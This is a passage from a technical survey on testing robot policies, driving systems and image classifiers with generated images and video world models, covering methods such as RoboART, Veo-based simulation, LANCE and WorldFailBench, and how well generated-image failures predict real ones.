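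The ranking depends on two settings, the number of neighbours k and the number of training frames used for comparison. Across the settings the team tried, the rank correlation ranged from 0.49 to 0.79 for the hybrid policy and from 0.17 to 0.75 for the plain one. The table uses some of the best settings, which differ between the policies. An engineer with a new policy could not identify them without the hardware trials that RoboART is supposed to avoid.

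The real frames did not improve the predictions overall, so the image editor is probably not the main source of error. The comparison is rough because there were only about 20 real frames per condition. The smaller sample alone would raise the hybrid policy's mean error from 0.10 to about 0.13, but the error rose to 0.20, so some of the accuracy on edited frames may be luck. For the plain policy, the usual threshold flagged most of the real frames, so the team manually raised R from 0.65 to 0.80. This moved the threshold from the 47th to the 57th smallest of 70 scores.

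The team retrained the hybrid policy with about 100 new demonstrations in each of the three conditions with the worst predictions. Its success rate then rose two- to sevenfold in those conditions and two- to fivefold under the other coloured lights and mats.

### What an edited first frame leaves out

RoboART edits the overhead and wrist images separately, so the same trash can may have a different shape or position in each. Because the policy combines both views, a mismatch between them may be unfamiliar to it even if a real trash can would not be. In that case, the predicted success rate is too low.

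Edits for coloured light tint the picture but leave the shadows unchanged, while a real change of lighting alters them. The table-height edit is cruder, because Imagen only recolours the mat and the program then enlarges the part of the picture that shows the table. This makes the mat and a tall can grow by the same factor, but if the table were actually closer to the camera, the top of the can would grow more than the mat.

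The first frame shows the scene before the arm has moved, so it can't show a toy slipping out of the gripper or the wrist camera's view just before contact. Some changes don't appear in any frame. For example, a can full of sand looks like an empty one, so RoboART predicts the same success rate for both.

Even with perfect images, a policy may handle an unfamiliar scene well, in which case the prediction is too pessimistic. The opposite error is more dangerous. If a policy's embedding doesn't reflect the presence of a wine glass on the mat, the program classifies the scene as normal and predicts success, but the arm may knock the glass over. Baresi and colleagues also measured how unfamiliar their driving conditions were, but they then had the networks drive in all of them.

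### Running the policy inside a generated video

A video world model can generate the rest of the episode. As in the closed-loop driving tests, each movement the policy chooses determines the next generated images. *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025), an early test of this approach, found that it ranked policies in the right order, although realistic contact between the arm and objects remained difficult to generate.

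Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, predicted robot-arm failures from edited images at Google DeepMind using Veo 2, a text-to-video diffusion model. They fine-tuned Veo on robot recordings to generate video from the current images and a sequence of robot positions. It generates all four camera views as tiles of one picture, which helps keep them consistent.

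The team compared eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy on five tasks for a two-armed robot. The 80 combinations of scene and instruction included rephrased instructions, spelling mistakes and other languages. Each generated episode lasted eight seconds, and people judged whether it succeeded. The predicted success rates ranked the versions accurately and rose roughly in line with the real rates, but were lower. They can therefore help choose between two policies, but not decide whether one is reliable enough to use.

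To test new conditions, the team used Gemini 2.5 Flash Image to edit the overhead frame from instructions, as in RoboART. A second fine-tuned version of Veo then generated the other three camera views from the edited frame, so the team didn't have to edit each view separately. The team also rebuilt the edited scenes on real tables, and ran more than 1,600 real trials across the whole study.

For the best policy, the video model predicted that small and large plush toys on the table would affect success least, a coloured cloth more, and an unfamiliar object to pick up most. The correlation between predicted and real success over these four conditions was 0.86. With only four points, a correlation at least that high would occur about 7% of the time even if predicted and real success were unrelated.

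The team also measured the order of the conditions with the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV):

MMRV = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|,

where R is the real success rate and the maximum covers only the conditions j that the model puts in the wrong order relative to i. A perfect order scores zero. The four conditions scored 0.06, so the order was not quite perfect. One swapped pair with real success rates 12 percentage points apart would give this score, since (0.12 + 0.12 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.06.

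A generated episode can also show how a policy fails, which an anomaly score cannot. In one video, the policy was instructed to put a pink brush in a bowl, but the arm reached for a banana. Many of this policy's failures with unfamiliar objects involved reaching for the wrong object, and an engineer can respond by collecting demonstrations with a wider range of objects.

### A hand next to the red block

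Choromanski and colleagues also used edited scenes for tests that would be dangerous to stage. They kept only scenes in which the hazard depends on what the robot does. An instruction to pour bleach over a laptop is unsafe whichever policy controls the robot, so a separate filter can block it without simulation.

In one scene, a person's hand lay near a red block, and the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!" In the generated video, the gripper touched the hand on its way to the block. In a second scene, the instruction was to close a laptop that had a pair of scissors lying on it. The robot in the video closed the lid without first moving the scissors, which could break the screen. The team then set up both scenes with real props, and the policy behaved in the same unsafe way.

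These examples show that the method can find real hazards. But the team does not report how many unsafe videos they checked, or how many of those checks failed to reproduce the behaviour. They also didn't test scenes where the video model predicted safe behaviour, so the number of missed hazards is unknown.

The model still simulates contact with small objects poorly. In one generated video, a new object spontaneously appeared while the gripper was handling another. The model also can't yet simulate longer tasks, which would require consistent video of a minute or more. The team considers this an unsolved problem.

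### High correlations and small differences

Papers on other video models report even closer agreement with real robots. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88 between predicted and real success rates, and *PiL-World* (2026) reports 0.94 across combinations of tasks and policy versions. Differences in task difficulty can account for part of such a correlation. If a model correctly predicts only that stacking cups is harder than pushing a block, its predictions will correlate with real success across tasks even if it can't distinguish between two policies.

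*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 for six policies, each on the same 90 real sessions. Instead of running the policy inside the video, the model generated each video from the first image and the movements that the policy had made on the real robot, and GPT-5 judged the result. The movements contain clues about the outcome, since an arm that missed a cup may go back for it. Because the check needs movements from a real run, it can't predict success in a condition that nobody has tried.

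*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang et al., 2026) reports a stricter test of seven robot world models. It correlates each model's success rates with those from a conventional simulator, RoboTwin, across five policies within each of 20 tasks, so differences between tasks cannot raise the correlations. The best model's average correlation was 0.60, and the other six ranged from −0.31 to 0.26. A second run of RoboTwin had an average correlation of 0.94 with the first, so chance differences between runs don't explain the low figures.

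The benchmark also tests whether a world model can predict when a small change will make a policy fail, as RoboART tries to do from a single frame. The team changed an object's position, angle or size in small steps and chose 60 pairs of neighbouring conditions between which a policy's success rate differed by at least 30 percentage points. The world models underestimated the difference in 400 of 420 comparisons.

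In one example, a policy's success rate in the simulator fell from 100% to 0% when a bottle's angle changed from −60° to −80°. Of seven world models, four predicted that the policy would do better at −80°, one predicted no change, and two predicted a fall of only 20 percentage points. A tester relying on any of them would have missed most of the drop. This change is geometric, so the results don't show how well the models handle a new mat or lamp.

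A world model can also predict the right number of failures but misidentify their cause. In a task of sorting blocks by size, one policy failed while grasping the small block in 66% of the simulator's episodes and while placing it in 16%. The world model DreamDojo predicted 6% and 46%. An engineer who trusted DreamDojo would collect new demonstrations of placing blocks when the policy needed practice grasping them.

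### Videos in which failures succeed

These errors may occur partly because the training data contains too few failures. If a model has seen mostly successful demonstrations, it can learn that an arm reaching for a cup ends up holding it, wherever the fingers close. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this by altering the movements in successful demonstrations, for example by opening the gripper too early. They ran the altered movements in a simulator to see which really failed.

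A world model fine-tuned on the official data predicted success for 80% of 484 failed attempts. Its average score for successful attempts was almost the same as for failed ones, so the scores did not distinguish the two. Further training on the altered movements and their true outcomes reduced the rate of false success predictions from 80% to between 30% and 43% in four training runs. In the run with the largest reduction, the model also wrongly predicted failure for 38% of good movements, up from 31%.

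The team repeated the test with a real arm and a video model. When the model was trained only on successes, 27 of 30 videos of failed movements looked more like a success than a failure. Including failures in the training reduced this to 10 of 30.

This overestimate is the opposite of the error in the Veo results, where predicted success was too low. *GE-Sim 2.0* (2026) likewise found that Ctrl-World, another robot world model, tends to underestimate success. The same model can make both errors. It may show a cup in the gripper after a bad grasp in one episode, and in another blur the cup so badly that a good policy can't find it. The two errors partly cancel out in a success rate, which is another reason to look at individual failures.

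The judge can add its own errors. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports that a VLM judge rated generated episodes about one point higher than people did on a 0-to-5 scale, and sometimes gave the top score to episodes in which nothing had moved.

### Asking the video model for a failure

The same movement can have several outcomes. If a robot drops an open bag of coffee from high above the table, the beans may or may not spill, and a model that generates only one video may show no spill. *StressDream* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) uses a text prompt to search for the harmful outcome. The prompt describes the failure, such as "the coffee beans spill", while the robot's movements stay fixed.

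The search changes the random noise from which the video starts. After each attempt, a VLM answers whether the video matches the prompt, and the program adjusts the noise to increase

log p(yes) − log p(no).

Without a further constraint, this search finds noise unlike any used to train the model, and the video becomes implausible. A second term therefore keeps the noise statistically normal. For the robot model, a starting noise of 57,600 random numbers almost always has a length close to √57,600 = 240, so the program penalises other lengths. It also penalises patterns in the noise.

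On 100 recorded failures, the directed search showed a failure in 94% of cases, compared with 54% for ordinary sampling with the same computing budget. Because all 100 cases were real failures, these figures don't measure how often the search invents a failure for a safe movement. Seo and colleagues offer some reassurance with individual examples in which the search did not make beans spill from a closed bag or sticky sweets fall out of an open one. They also used the search to find risky demonstrations and gave these less weight in training. The resulting policy succeeded in 71% of real trials, compared with 39% for a policy trained on the same demonstrations with equal weights.

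The search can find only failures that the video model can generate. When the team prompted a driving model for a collision, it generated none until they fine-tuned it on recordings of collisions. A policy may therefore pass every test in such a model only because the model's training videos lacked examples of the relevant failures.

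## Language models that propose and describe failure conditions

People wrote most of the test conditions described so far. Baresi and colleagues sorted through 52 driving conditions from an international standard, and Majumdar and colleagues picked twelve changes to a tabletop scene. A hand-written list takes work to extend and can leave out conditions that cause failures. Since 2023, researchers have given parts of this work to language models and VLMs. One model proposes a condition, an image generator produces images of it, the system under test responds to them, and another model describes the images on which the system failed. Researchers can then use the description to choose what to try next.

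Researchers built much of this loop for image classifiers, which name the main object in a picture. Classifiers are easy to test because the picture's label serves as the oracle, but like perception modules, they don't choose actions.

### One change to a caption

Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues (2023), in *LANCE*, built an early automatic proposer for ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs.

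1. A captioning model describes a photograph, for example as a hockey puck on a wooden table.
2. A language model changes one aspect of the caption: the subject, another object, an adjective, the background or the medium (a painting instead of a photograph). The team fine-tuned this model with LoRA on about 600 edits written by GPT-3.5.
3. A filter removes edits that would change the label, such as replacing the puck with a ball.
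4. Stable Diffusion redraws the photograph to match the new caption. It reuses attention weights from the original picture for some of the denoising steps, so that the rest of the scene stays the same.
5. The classifier labels the new picture, and the team compares its accuracy with its accuracy on the originals.

The test covered 15 classes for which classifiers tend to rely on the surroundings.

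| Classifier | Original photographs | Redrawn, caption unchanged | One random word replaced | LANCE edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 79.9% | 78.8% | 74.0% |
| ViT-B | 85.4% | 85.4% | 81.9% | 79.0% |
| ConvNeXt | 85.4% | 85.2% | 85.8% | 81.2% |
| CLIP | 56.3% | 55.9% | 50.1% | 48.3% |

Redrawing a photograph from its own caption hardly changed accuracy, so the redrawing alone doesn't explain the drop. This control can't rule out faults that appear only when the generator has to change something. Fifteen people judged a sample of 50 edited images and found the original label still fitted 95% of the time. Errors on the other 5% may be false failures. For ResNet-50, which gets about 80% of the originals right, such images could account for up to 4 of the 5.9 points lost. For ConvNeXt, they could account for the entire drop. One failed edit turned a typewriter into a stapler,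 although the photograph's label was "space bar".

In LANCE, changing the background reduced performance the most. To find failures that apply to a whole class rather than a single image, LANCE grouped similar word changes and looked for the groups that lowered the classifier's confidence most. For example, ResNet-50 recognised a dog sled behind huskies but not behind schnauzers. An engineer can act on such a finding, but LANCE changes only one thing at a time, so it can't find failures that require two changes together.

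### The minivan in the snowy forest

Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023) searched for such combinations in *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*. The work comes from Bosch, which also produced SCROD later that year. The tester lists attributes and their possible values, and a program inserts the values into a fixed sentence. For minivans, the attributes were viewpoint, size, colour, weather and background, which give 18,720 possible prompts. The program tested 1,230 of them, chosen so that every combination of values for any three attributes appears at least once. It generated 16 images per prompt and ranked the prompts by the classifier's median confidence.

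One prompt near the top was "rear view of small orange minivan in front of snowy forest". A vision transformer labelled 300 of 1,000 such images as snowploughs, although changing only one attribute did not mislead it. The team's plausible explanation is that snowploughs are more often orange than minivans and more often stand in snow, and that a rear view doesn't show that the plough is missing.

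Another classifier, VGG16, made this mistake on 25% of the generated images, while ConvNeXt made it on only 1%. The team takes this as indirect evidence that the images do show minivans. They also selected 16 real photographs that matched the prompt, of which VGG16 got 8 wrong and ConvNeXt 6. A tester who had only the generated images would have missed this apparent weakness in ConvNeXt.

Spelling out the attributes in the prompt matters because an image generator otherwise draws what is common. Metzen and colleagues generated 40,000 pictures with the prompt "An image of a car" and sorted them into 100 combinations of colour, background and type. At least one combination made up less than 0.01% of the pictures, but every combination made up at least 0.5% when the prompts named each one in turn.

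The choice of generator also affected the search. In a trial with planted errors, Stable Diffusion 1.5 gave much better results than the newer versions 2.0 and 2.1 because it followed the prompt more closely. The number of denoising steps mattered less, and five were enough even though the images looked considerably worse.

### Counting the tests

Suppose a tester describes street scenes with six attributes (weather, time of day, road surface, vehicle ahead, its colour and the background), each with five values. The full grid has 5⁶ = 15,625 scenes. The table compares this grid with plans that need fewer images, assuming 16 images per scene.

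| Plan | Scenes | Images | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full grid | 15,625 | 250,000 | Everything |
| Every combination of three values | 125 | 2,000 | All 2,500 triples, all 375 pairs |
| Every combination of two values | 25 | 400 | All 375 pairs, a fifth of the triples |
| One change at a time from a baseline | 25 | 400 | 135 of the 375 pairs |
| One pass of a feedback-guided search | 25 | 400 | Depends on the results along the way |

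Testing many combinations in the same scene reduces the number of scenes needed. A scene with six attributes contains 15 pairs of values, so 25 well-chosen scenes can cover all 375 pairs. It also contains 20 triples, so 125 scenes can cover all 2,500. This example happens to allow the smallest possible number of scenes in both cases. When attributes have different numbers of values, a program usually needs more than the minimum.

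At SCROD's speed of just under a minute per image, the full grid would take one GPU almost six months, and the triples would take about 33 hours. But with the triples, a failure that requires four particular values has only a one in five chance of being among the 125 scenes.

A feedback-guided search uses each result to choose the next scene. It might start from an ordinary street, try the four other values of the first attribute, keep whichever value causes the most failures, and move to the second attribute. With six attributes, one pass takes 1 + 6 × 4 = 25 scenes. If a failure depends on three values, and the failure rate rises from 5% to 15%, 30% and 60% as each is added, a single pass finds all three given enough images per scene. Sixteen images per scene are too few to detect the first increase, since they would contain about one failure at 5% and two or three at 15%.

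If the failure rate stays at zero until all three values are present, the search has no feedback to guide it. Choosing scenes at random would take 125 attempts on average to find the failure, whereas the plan that covers all triples is certain to include it within 125. Combinatorial coverage therefore suits sudden failures like this one, while feedback is useful when the failure rate rises gradually.

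### Searching where the failures are

A search that only maximizes failure rate tends to return many versions of one failure. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (2026) addresses this problem for robot policies that follow written instructions. Its method, Q-DEG, searches for scenes in which the policy fails often, and also for scenes that produce different activations inside the policy just before it chooses an action. It produces a map of success rates across different kinds of scene. Q-DEG varies physics simulator settings rather than a prompt, but a prompt search could use the same criteria.

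*A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) adds retraining to the loop. It measures a driving model's failure rate across conditions and levels of difficulty, generates more training data where the model still fails, retrains the model and measures again. The study covers a pedestrian stepping out from behind an obstacle and giving way at an intersection with stop signs. On a full-size vehicle, one retrained model passed a target scenario safely in 4 of 5 attempts, compared with 1 of 5 before retraining. If retraining had no effect, an improvement at least this large would occur about 10% of the time.

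The proposer itself can also learn from the results. In *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026) train one VLM to ask questions about photographs that another VLM answers wrongly. In outline, the reward for a question is

R = Δ · V · (1 − C) − P.

V is 1 if the question is clear and answerable from the image, and C is 1 if the target model answered correctly. Δ shrinks when a question resembles those that have already worked, and P is a penalty for invalid questions. Without V and P, the questioner could earn rewards by asking unanswerable questions. A proposer for camera-based controllers would need the same protection against invalid images.

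### Putting the failures into words

Chegini and Feizi (2023), in *Identifying and Mitigating Model Failures through Few-shot CLIP-aided Diffusion Generation*, automated the search for what failing images have in common. They asked ChatGPT for phrases describing uncommon backgrounds for each ImageNet class, then used CLIP to compare each misclassified photograph with the phrases for its class. CLIP turns the photograph and each phrase into vectors, and the program picks the phrase whose vector is most similar to the photograph's. The phrases picked most often become the description of the failures. In one example, a ResNet labelled a wallet lying in a jungle as a mushroom.

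CLIP always picks a phrase, even if none fits. A phrase's count among the failures is also hard to interpret without its count among the successes. Chegini and Feizi report that errors on the tench, a freshwater fish, mostly occurred when a person was holding it. If most photographs of tench show someone holding the fish, most of the failures will too, whatever caused them.

CLIP's text encoder also gives nearly the same vector to some sentences with different meanings. *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models* (Tong, Jones and Steinhardt, 2023) reports 14 kinds of such sentences, including ones that differ in a negation, a number or a spatial relation. A CLIP-based description therefore can't reliably distinguish a cyclist to the left of a van from one to the right. Image generators that encode their prompts with CLIP have the same weakness, so a prompt for a scene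 with no cars in the left lane may well produce an image with some. Five generators failed on 80% of the paper's sentence pairs, compared with 20.5% of the pairs from a baseline.

According to *FailureAtlas* (2025), later methods replaced CLIP clusters with tags because the clusters were often incoherent and hard to interpret. Tags such as "occluded" or "night" are clearer, but a plain list can't express that one object is hiding another. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses whole sentences as hypotheses about when object detectors fail. A language model suggests some from general knowledge, such as a bicycle lying on the ground. Others come from a VLM's captions of the test images, which can reveal peculiarities of the dataset.

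For each object u and hypothesis h, a VLM then answers whether h is true of u. The program reads off the model's raw scores for the two possible answers and computes

c = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no)).

If z_yes is 2 and z_no is 0, c is 0.88. A good description of a failure should fit the errors better than the successes, so the detector's error rate should rise with c. The program sorts the objects by c, fits a straight line to the errors within a sliding window, and keeps the hypothesis if the steepest slope exceeds 0.2.

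This check is lenient if the window is small. For example, five objects with scores from 0.90 to 0.94 give a slope of 30 if the detector missed only the two with the highest scores. Zhang and colleagues also tried a stricter version requiring a rank correlation of at least 0.5 and statistical significance. To evaluate the method, three experts defined 42 kinds of error in over 12,000 images from everyday, driving and face datasets, and annotators spent 1,500 hours marking examples. On detection errors, GH-ESD reached a precision of 0.73 among its ten top-ranked results, compared with 0.63 for the earlier methods.

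### Checking a description on new images

A description may fit the failures already found only by chance. Researchers can test this directly by generating new images from the description and from a control prompt, then comparing the controller's failure rates on the two sets.

Suppose a braking controller fails on 12 of 100 generated scenes with a van parked ahead. The phrase "low sun" describes 9 of the 12 failures but also 30 of the 88 passes, so the failure rate is 9 in 39 (23%) with low sun and 3 in 61 (5%) without it. The tester notices that the van is also white in most of those nine failures, and generates 50 new images for each combination of sun height and van color, using the same layouts and seeds for every combination.

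| Prompt | Failures in 50 images | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dark van, overcast | 3 | 6% |
| White van, overcast | 4 | 8% |
| Dark van, low sun | 8 | 16% |
| White van, low sun | 17 | 34% |

The controller fails 28 percentage points more often on white vans in low sun than on dark vans under cloud. The 95% interval is about 13 to 43 points, so the description matches a real difference in failure rate, at least on generated images.

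The evidence that the combination matters is weaker. If the two effects simply added up, the last row would show 6 + 2 + 10 = 18%. The observed rate is 16 points higher, but the interval for this excess runs from about −3 to 35 points. With 200 images per prompt and the same rates, the interval would exclude zero.

The tester still has to look at the failures. If the generator had failed to draw a visible van in the glare in 9 of the 17 failure images, only 8 of the 41 valid images, or 20%, would be failures. Adding the separate effects predicts about that rate, so the supposed interaction would have come from the generator.

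*VLTEST* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026) uses the same four-way comparison to test VLMs, with one change to the picture and one to the question. It reports a joint failure only if the model answers correctly with each change alone. A VLM judge decides whether the changed input still has the same correct answer before seeing the tested model's reply, so the reply can't influence that decision.

The four-way check rejected 22.5% of the apparent joint failures, mostly because the combined input itself did not pass the judge. Of the remaining failures for which the tested model gave scores, only 16.5% were interactions that the sum of the two separate effects did not predict. Human labels agreed with the judge on 88.8% to 94.6% of the reported failures, so 5.4% to 11.2% were still false.

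New examples written from a description can also show how good the description is. Tong and colleagues had GPT-4 write new sentence pairs from each of their 14 descriptions, and for 12 of them the pairs produced the expected failure at least half the time. Vague descriptions do worse. For failures that three language models had all found, new pairs produced the expected failure 69.5% of the time when written from GPT-3.5's descriptions, 80.2% from GPT-4's and 83.3% from Claude's.

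Chegini and Feizi retrained the last layer of 40 classifiers on generated images of the described failures, and accuracy on difficult groups of images rose by about 21%. Such a gain supports the description only if retraining on the same number of images with ordinary backgrounds raises accuracy less.

### Two uses on robots

*Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) uses a VLM to propose changes to shapes instead of images. The program slightly deforms a familiar object by moving a few points chosen by the VLM, until a robot policy can no longer handle the object. In grasping, the VLM's points brought the policy close to failure in fewer rounds than points chosen by people, without deforming the objects more. A model that has learned from pictures and text where people hold a mug can apparently guess which changes would make the mug harder to grasp. In a drawer-opening task,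 however, the points chosen by people made the policy fail almost completely right away. That policy uses data from the simulator instead of camera images. Embodied red teaming, a related approach, varies the written instruction and leaves the scene unchanged.

A VLM can also watch a robot and report that something has gone wrong. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024) introduced Sentinel, which combines a VLM with a statistical detector. The detector raises an alarm if the movements a policy plans are inconsistent from one moment to the next. It caught 99% of the failures in which a policy behaved erratically, but a policy can also fail while its planned movements stay consistent, such as by putting a cover down beside the object it should cover. According to *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), the detector alone caught only 12% of those failures.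 Sentinel as a whole caught 88% and raised false alarms 11% of the time.

The VLM needed video to be useful. Given a single image, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro recognised at most 7% of successful attempts as successes and reported nearly everything as a failure. Much stronger models have since replaced them, but a single frame still can't show whether the robot is about to finish.

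### Proposing what people already expect

Tong and colleagues asked language models for weaknesses of the text encoder without showing them the failures already collected. The models named only 2 of the 14 weaknesses, and new sentence pairs based on their answers produced failures just 29.3% of the time. The models found the other 12 by generalising from real failures. A tester who asks a language model for conditions that might confuse a driving system will probably get fog, glare and night, which testers already know to check.

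Asking for unusual conditions doesn't solve the problem. When Chegini and Feizi asked ChatGPT for uncommon backgrounds for a Siberian husky, its answers included the sky, caves and underwater. A car or household robot is unlikely to have to operate in these settings, which are far less ordinary than the snow-covered forest behind an orange minivan.

Training on known failures narrows the proposals further. Before any training, the questioner of Jain and colleagues found errors with 32.2% of its valid questions, which drew on 109 skills such as counting or judging positions. Fine-tuning it on published collections of VLM failures raised that share to 37.0% but reduced the number of skills to 99 and made the questions more alike. Their reward therefore includes a diversity term.

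Benchmarks can hide the problem. Experts defined 42 kinds of failure for the dataset that Zhang and colleagues built for GH-ESD, and the team replaced the detectors' output with the correct answer wherever an error didn't belong to one of those kinds. This makes scoring reliable, but a method that discovered a 43rd kind would get no credit for it.

### Misreading the scene

A VLM that describes failures must recognize what is in the image, and the images testers most want described are often dark, foggy or crowded. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar, 2026) tested six open VLMs on yes-or-no questions about road photographs, such as whether the driver should turn on the headlights. The best model answered 78.3% of the weather questions correctly.

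Some of the models tended to give whatever answer the question suggested. Moondream, the most extreme case, was right on 80.2% of the questions about night scenes, where "yes" is often correct, but on only 36.6% of those about clear days. When the team reversed a question by adding a negation, five of the six models did little or no better than guessing. They also reported hazards, such as wet roads, in scenes that had none, and often recommended an action even when given a blank image.

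The team then added fog, rain or snow to 24 clear scenes. On average, the models changed their answers in only 29.2% of cases. This is not an error rate, because some answers should stay the same, such as whether there is a traffic light when one remains visible through fog. The result still suggests caution in using a VLM to check whether an edit has produced the weather in the prompt or, as in RoboART, to select the best of several edits.

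All six models are small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and date from 2024 or 2025. The best current models are probably much better at this, but a tester who has to label 100,000 images may still choose a small one because it costs less.

A VLM's tendency to say yes does less harm if it also answers the same question about passing images. If it reports a wet road in 80% of the failures and 78% of the passes, that condition explains almost nothing about the failures, whether or not the roads were actually wet.

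In *Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation*, Cheng and Li (2026) blurred, darkened or partly covered street photographs. They report that VLMs shown these images mentioned objects that weren't there, left out pedestrians and signs, and gave inconsistent answers about whether it was safe to drive on. These errors were only weakly related to the quality of a segmentation network's output on the same images. Cheng and Li call the loss of segmentation quality moderate, which is true of the mildest darkening, where average IoU fell from 77% to 73%, but at the two stronger levels it fell to 48% and 26%. A person might also have trouble with images that dark.

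### A reason that isn't the cause

Some newer driving models write down a reason before they choose a path. The reasons from failed tests could serve as descriptions of what went wrong, if they are closely related to how the model drives. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested this relationship in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*.

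They took four such models and edited the reasoning while leaving the images alone. For example, they replaced a sentence about stopping for a pedestrian with one stating that the path was clear. The model then planned its path from the edited text. Since any change of wording might disturb the plan a little, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase with the same meaning:

Δ = d(edited meaning) − d(paraphrase),

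where d is the distance between the new path and the original one. If a false sentence moves the path by 0.5 metres and a paraphrase by 0.4, only 0.1 metres is due to the meaning. For comparison, the team also blanked the camera images. Changing the meaning of the text moved the path only slightly compared with blanking the cameras, in different models and on different benchmarks.

This can be good for safety, since a car should keep braking for a visible pedestrian even after someone has inserted "the path is clear". It also means that the sentence did not cause the braking, so an engineer who relies on such sentences to explain a crash may repair the wrong part. In one of the four models, the planner receives only an internal summary, not the written text.

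*Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) finds a similar gap in models that consider what would have happened if the cause of an accident had been absent. This reasoning made their explanations more varied and their decisions more cautious in general. A model that always brakes earlier will avoid some accidents without identifying their causes. The study concludes that the reasoning may act as a linguistic shortcut rather than an understanding of causes.

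Manalu and colleagues also changed the images, which is closer to what a tester can do with any controller. They found the object that a driving model gave as its reason, erased it from every camera view with a diffusion model, and ran the driving model again. Removing the object alone isn't enough, because a red glow on the road can still indicate a car. The team therefore chose an eraser that also removes shadows, reflections and glare, after people had rated its results 4.61 out of 5. They discarded scenes where traces remained. If a model gives a pedestrian as its reason for stopping but still stops after she and her shadow are erased, she was probably not the reason.

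## Whether failures on generated images also occur on real ones

Erasing a pedestrian from an image can show whether a driving model stopped because of her, but not whether failures on generated images would also occur with a real camera. How much this matters depends on what an engineer wants from the test.

Someone choosing between two versions of a controller only needs the generated tests to rank them correctly. Deciding whether the better version is good enough to use also requires its failure rate on generated images to be close to its real one. An engineer repairing a particular fault needs to know that the failure would also occur on the road. Most published evidence concerns ranking.

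### Forty models in five conditions

Loiseau, Vu and colleagues at the car-parts maker Valeo ran the main early test of whether generated images rank models in the same order as real ones (*Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, 2023). They compared how 40 public segmentation models, all trained only on Cityscapes, scored on generated images and on real photographs of the same conditions.

The team generated images using Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a ControlNet trained only on Cityscapes photographs, their segmentation masks and automatic captions. They made each test image from a Cityscapes validation mask and a caption ending in "in fog", "in rain", "in snow", "in night" or "in india", then used the mask as the correct answer for that image. The real photographs came from ACDC, a dataset of street scenes in bad weather and at night, and from the Indian Driving Dataset.

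The score was the mean intersection over union (mIoU), which is the average of the IoU over all classes:

mIoU = (1/C) Σ_c IoU_c.

Cityscapes has 19 classes, so C is 19. Every class has the same weight, so a model that outlines roads almost perfectly still scores much lower if it misses bicycles.

The table gives the correlation, across models, between the scores on generated and on real images. SDXL is a larger version of Stable Diffusion.

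| Condition | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL | Specialised method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.83 (GAN) |
| Rain | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.84 (GAN) |
| Snow | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.81 (GAN) |
| Fog | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.82 (physics-based fog) |
| India | 0.71 | 0.93 | None |

The GAN was trained on real photographs of the conditions, while the diffusion models needed only a prompt. With 40 models, a correlation of 0.85 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.73 to 0.92, so most of the differences between columns could be due to chance. The rise from 0.71 to 0.93 for India is large enough to suggest a better generator helps.

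A tester could also compare models by their scores on ordinary Cityscapes photographs, without generating any images. In fog, these scores predict performance about as well as scores on Stable Diffusion 1.5 images do, with a correlation of 0.78. At night, the correlation for ordinary scores is less than half that for generated images, so generated tests are most useful when the new condition differs greatly from the training data.

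About 500 generated images were enough for a stable correlation, but that number applies to comparing average scores, not to finding rare faults. If a model fails on one image in 1,000, a set of 500 has a 61% chance of containing no failures.

The correlations also varied by class, which the averages don't show. Over the five conditions, they ranged from 0.61 to 0.78 for cars and from 0.54 to 0.74 for roads, which matter most to a lane-keeping system. The correlation was close to zero for walls in fog (0.03) and slightly negative for bicycles in India (−0.16), where, the team notes, bicycles were rare.

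### A perfect correlation with the wrong failures

A correlation does not reflect how high the scores are or which images they came from. Suppose three models process the same ten scenes, once as real photographs and once as generated images.

| Model | Real scenes it fails | Real rate | Generated scenes it fails | Generated rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10% | 5, 6 | 20% |
| B | 1, 2 | 20% | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 40% |
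| C | 1, 2, 3 | 30% | 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 60% |

The correlation between failure rates on generated and real scenes is exactly 1, so the generated test ranks the models correctly. However, every failure rate is twice as high on the generated scenes, and no failure on a generated scene recurs on the corresponding real one. Fixing model C's failures on generated scenes 5 to 10 would therefore fix none of its failures on real scenes.

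The data from Loiseau and colleagues can't rule out such a mismatch, because the real photographs and the generated images show different streets. The comparisons of layout-conditioned generators give evidence that absolute scores on generated images are inaccurate. In those comparisons, UniAD's detection score on generated images was at best a little over half its score on real ones.

Ranking gets harder when the candidates are similar. The 40 models range from MobileNetV3, a small network for phones, to large transformers, but a company usually has to choose between versions of one system. If a generated score equals the real score plus random scatter of a fixed size, and the correlation is 0.85 over a wide range of models, it would fall to about 0.63 for candidates whose real scores are spread half as widely, and to 0.37 for a quarter of the spread. The correlation in the BEV2EGO occlusion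 check also depended on which models were included. It was 0.91 for five detectors and 0.66 for ten.

### Bathtubs on the road

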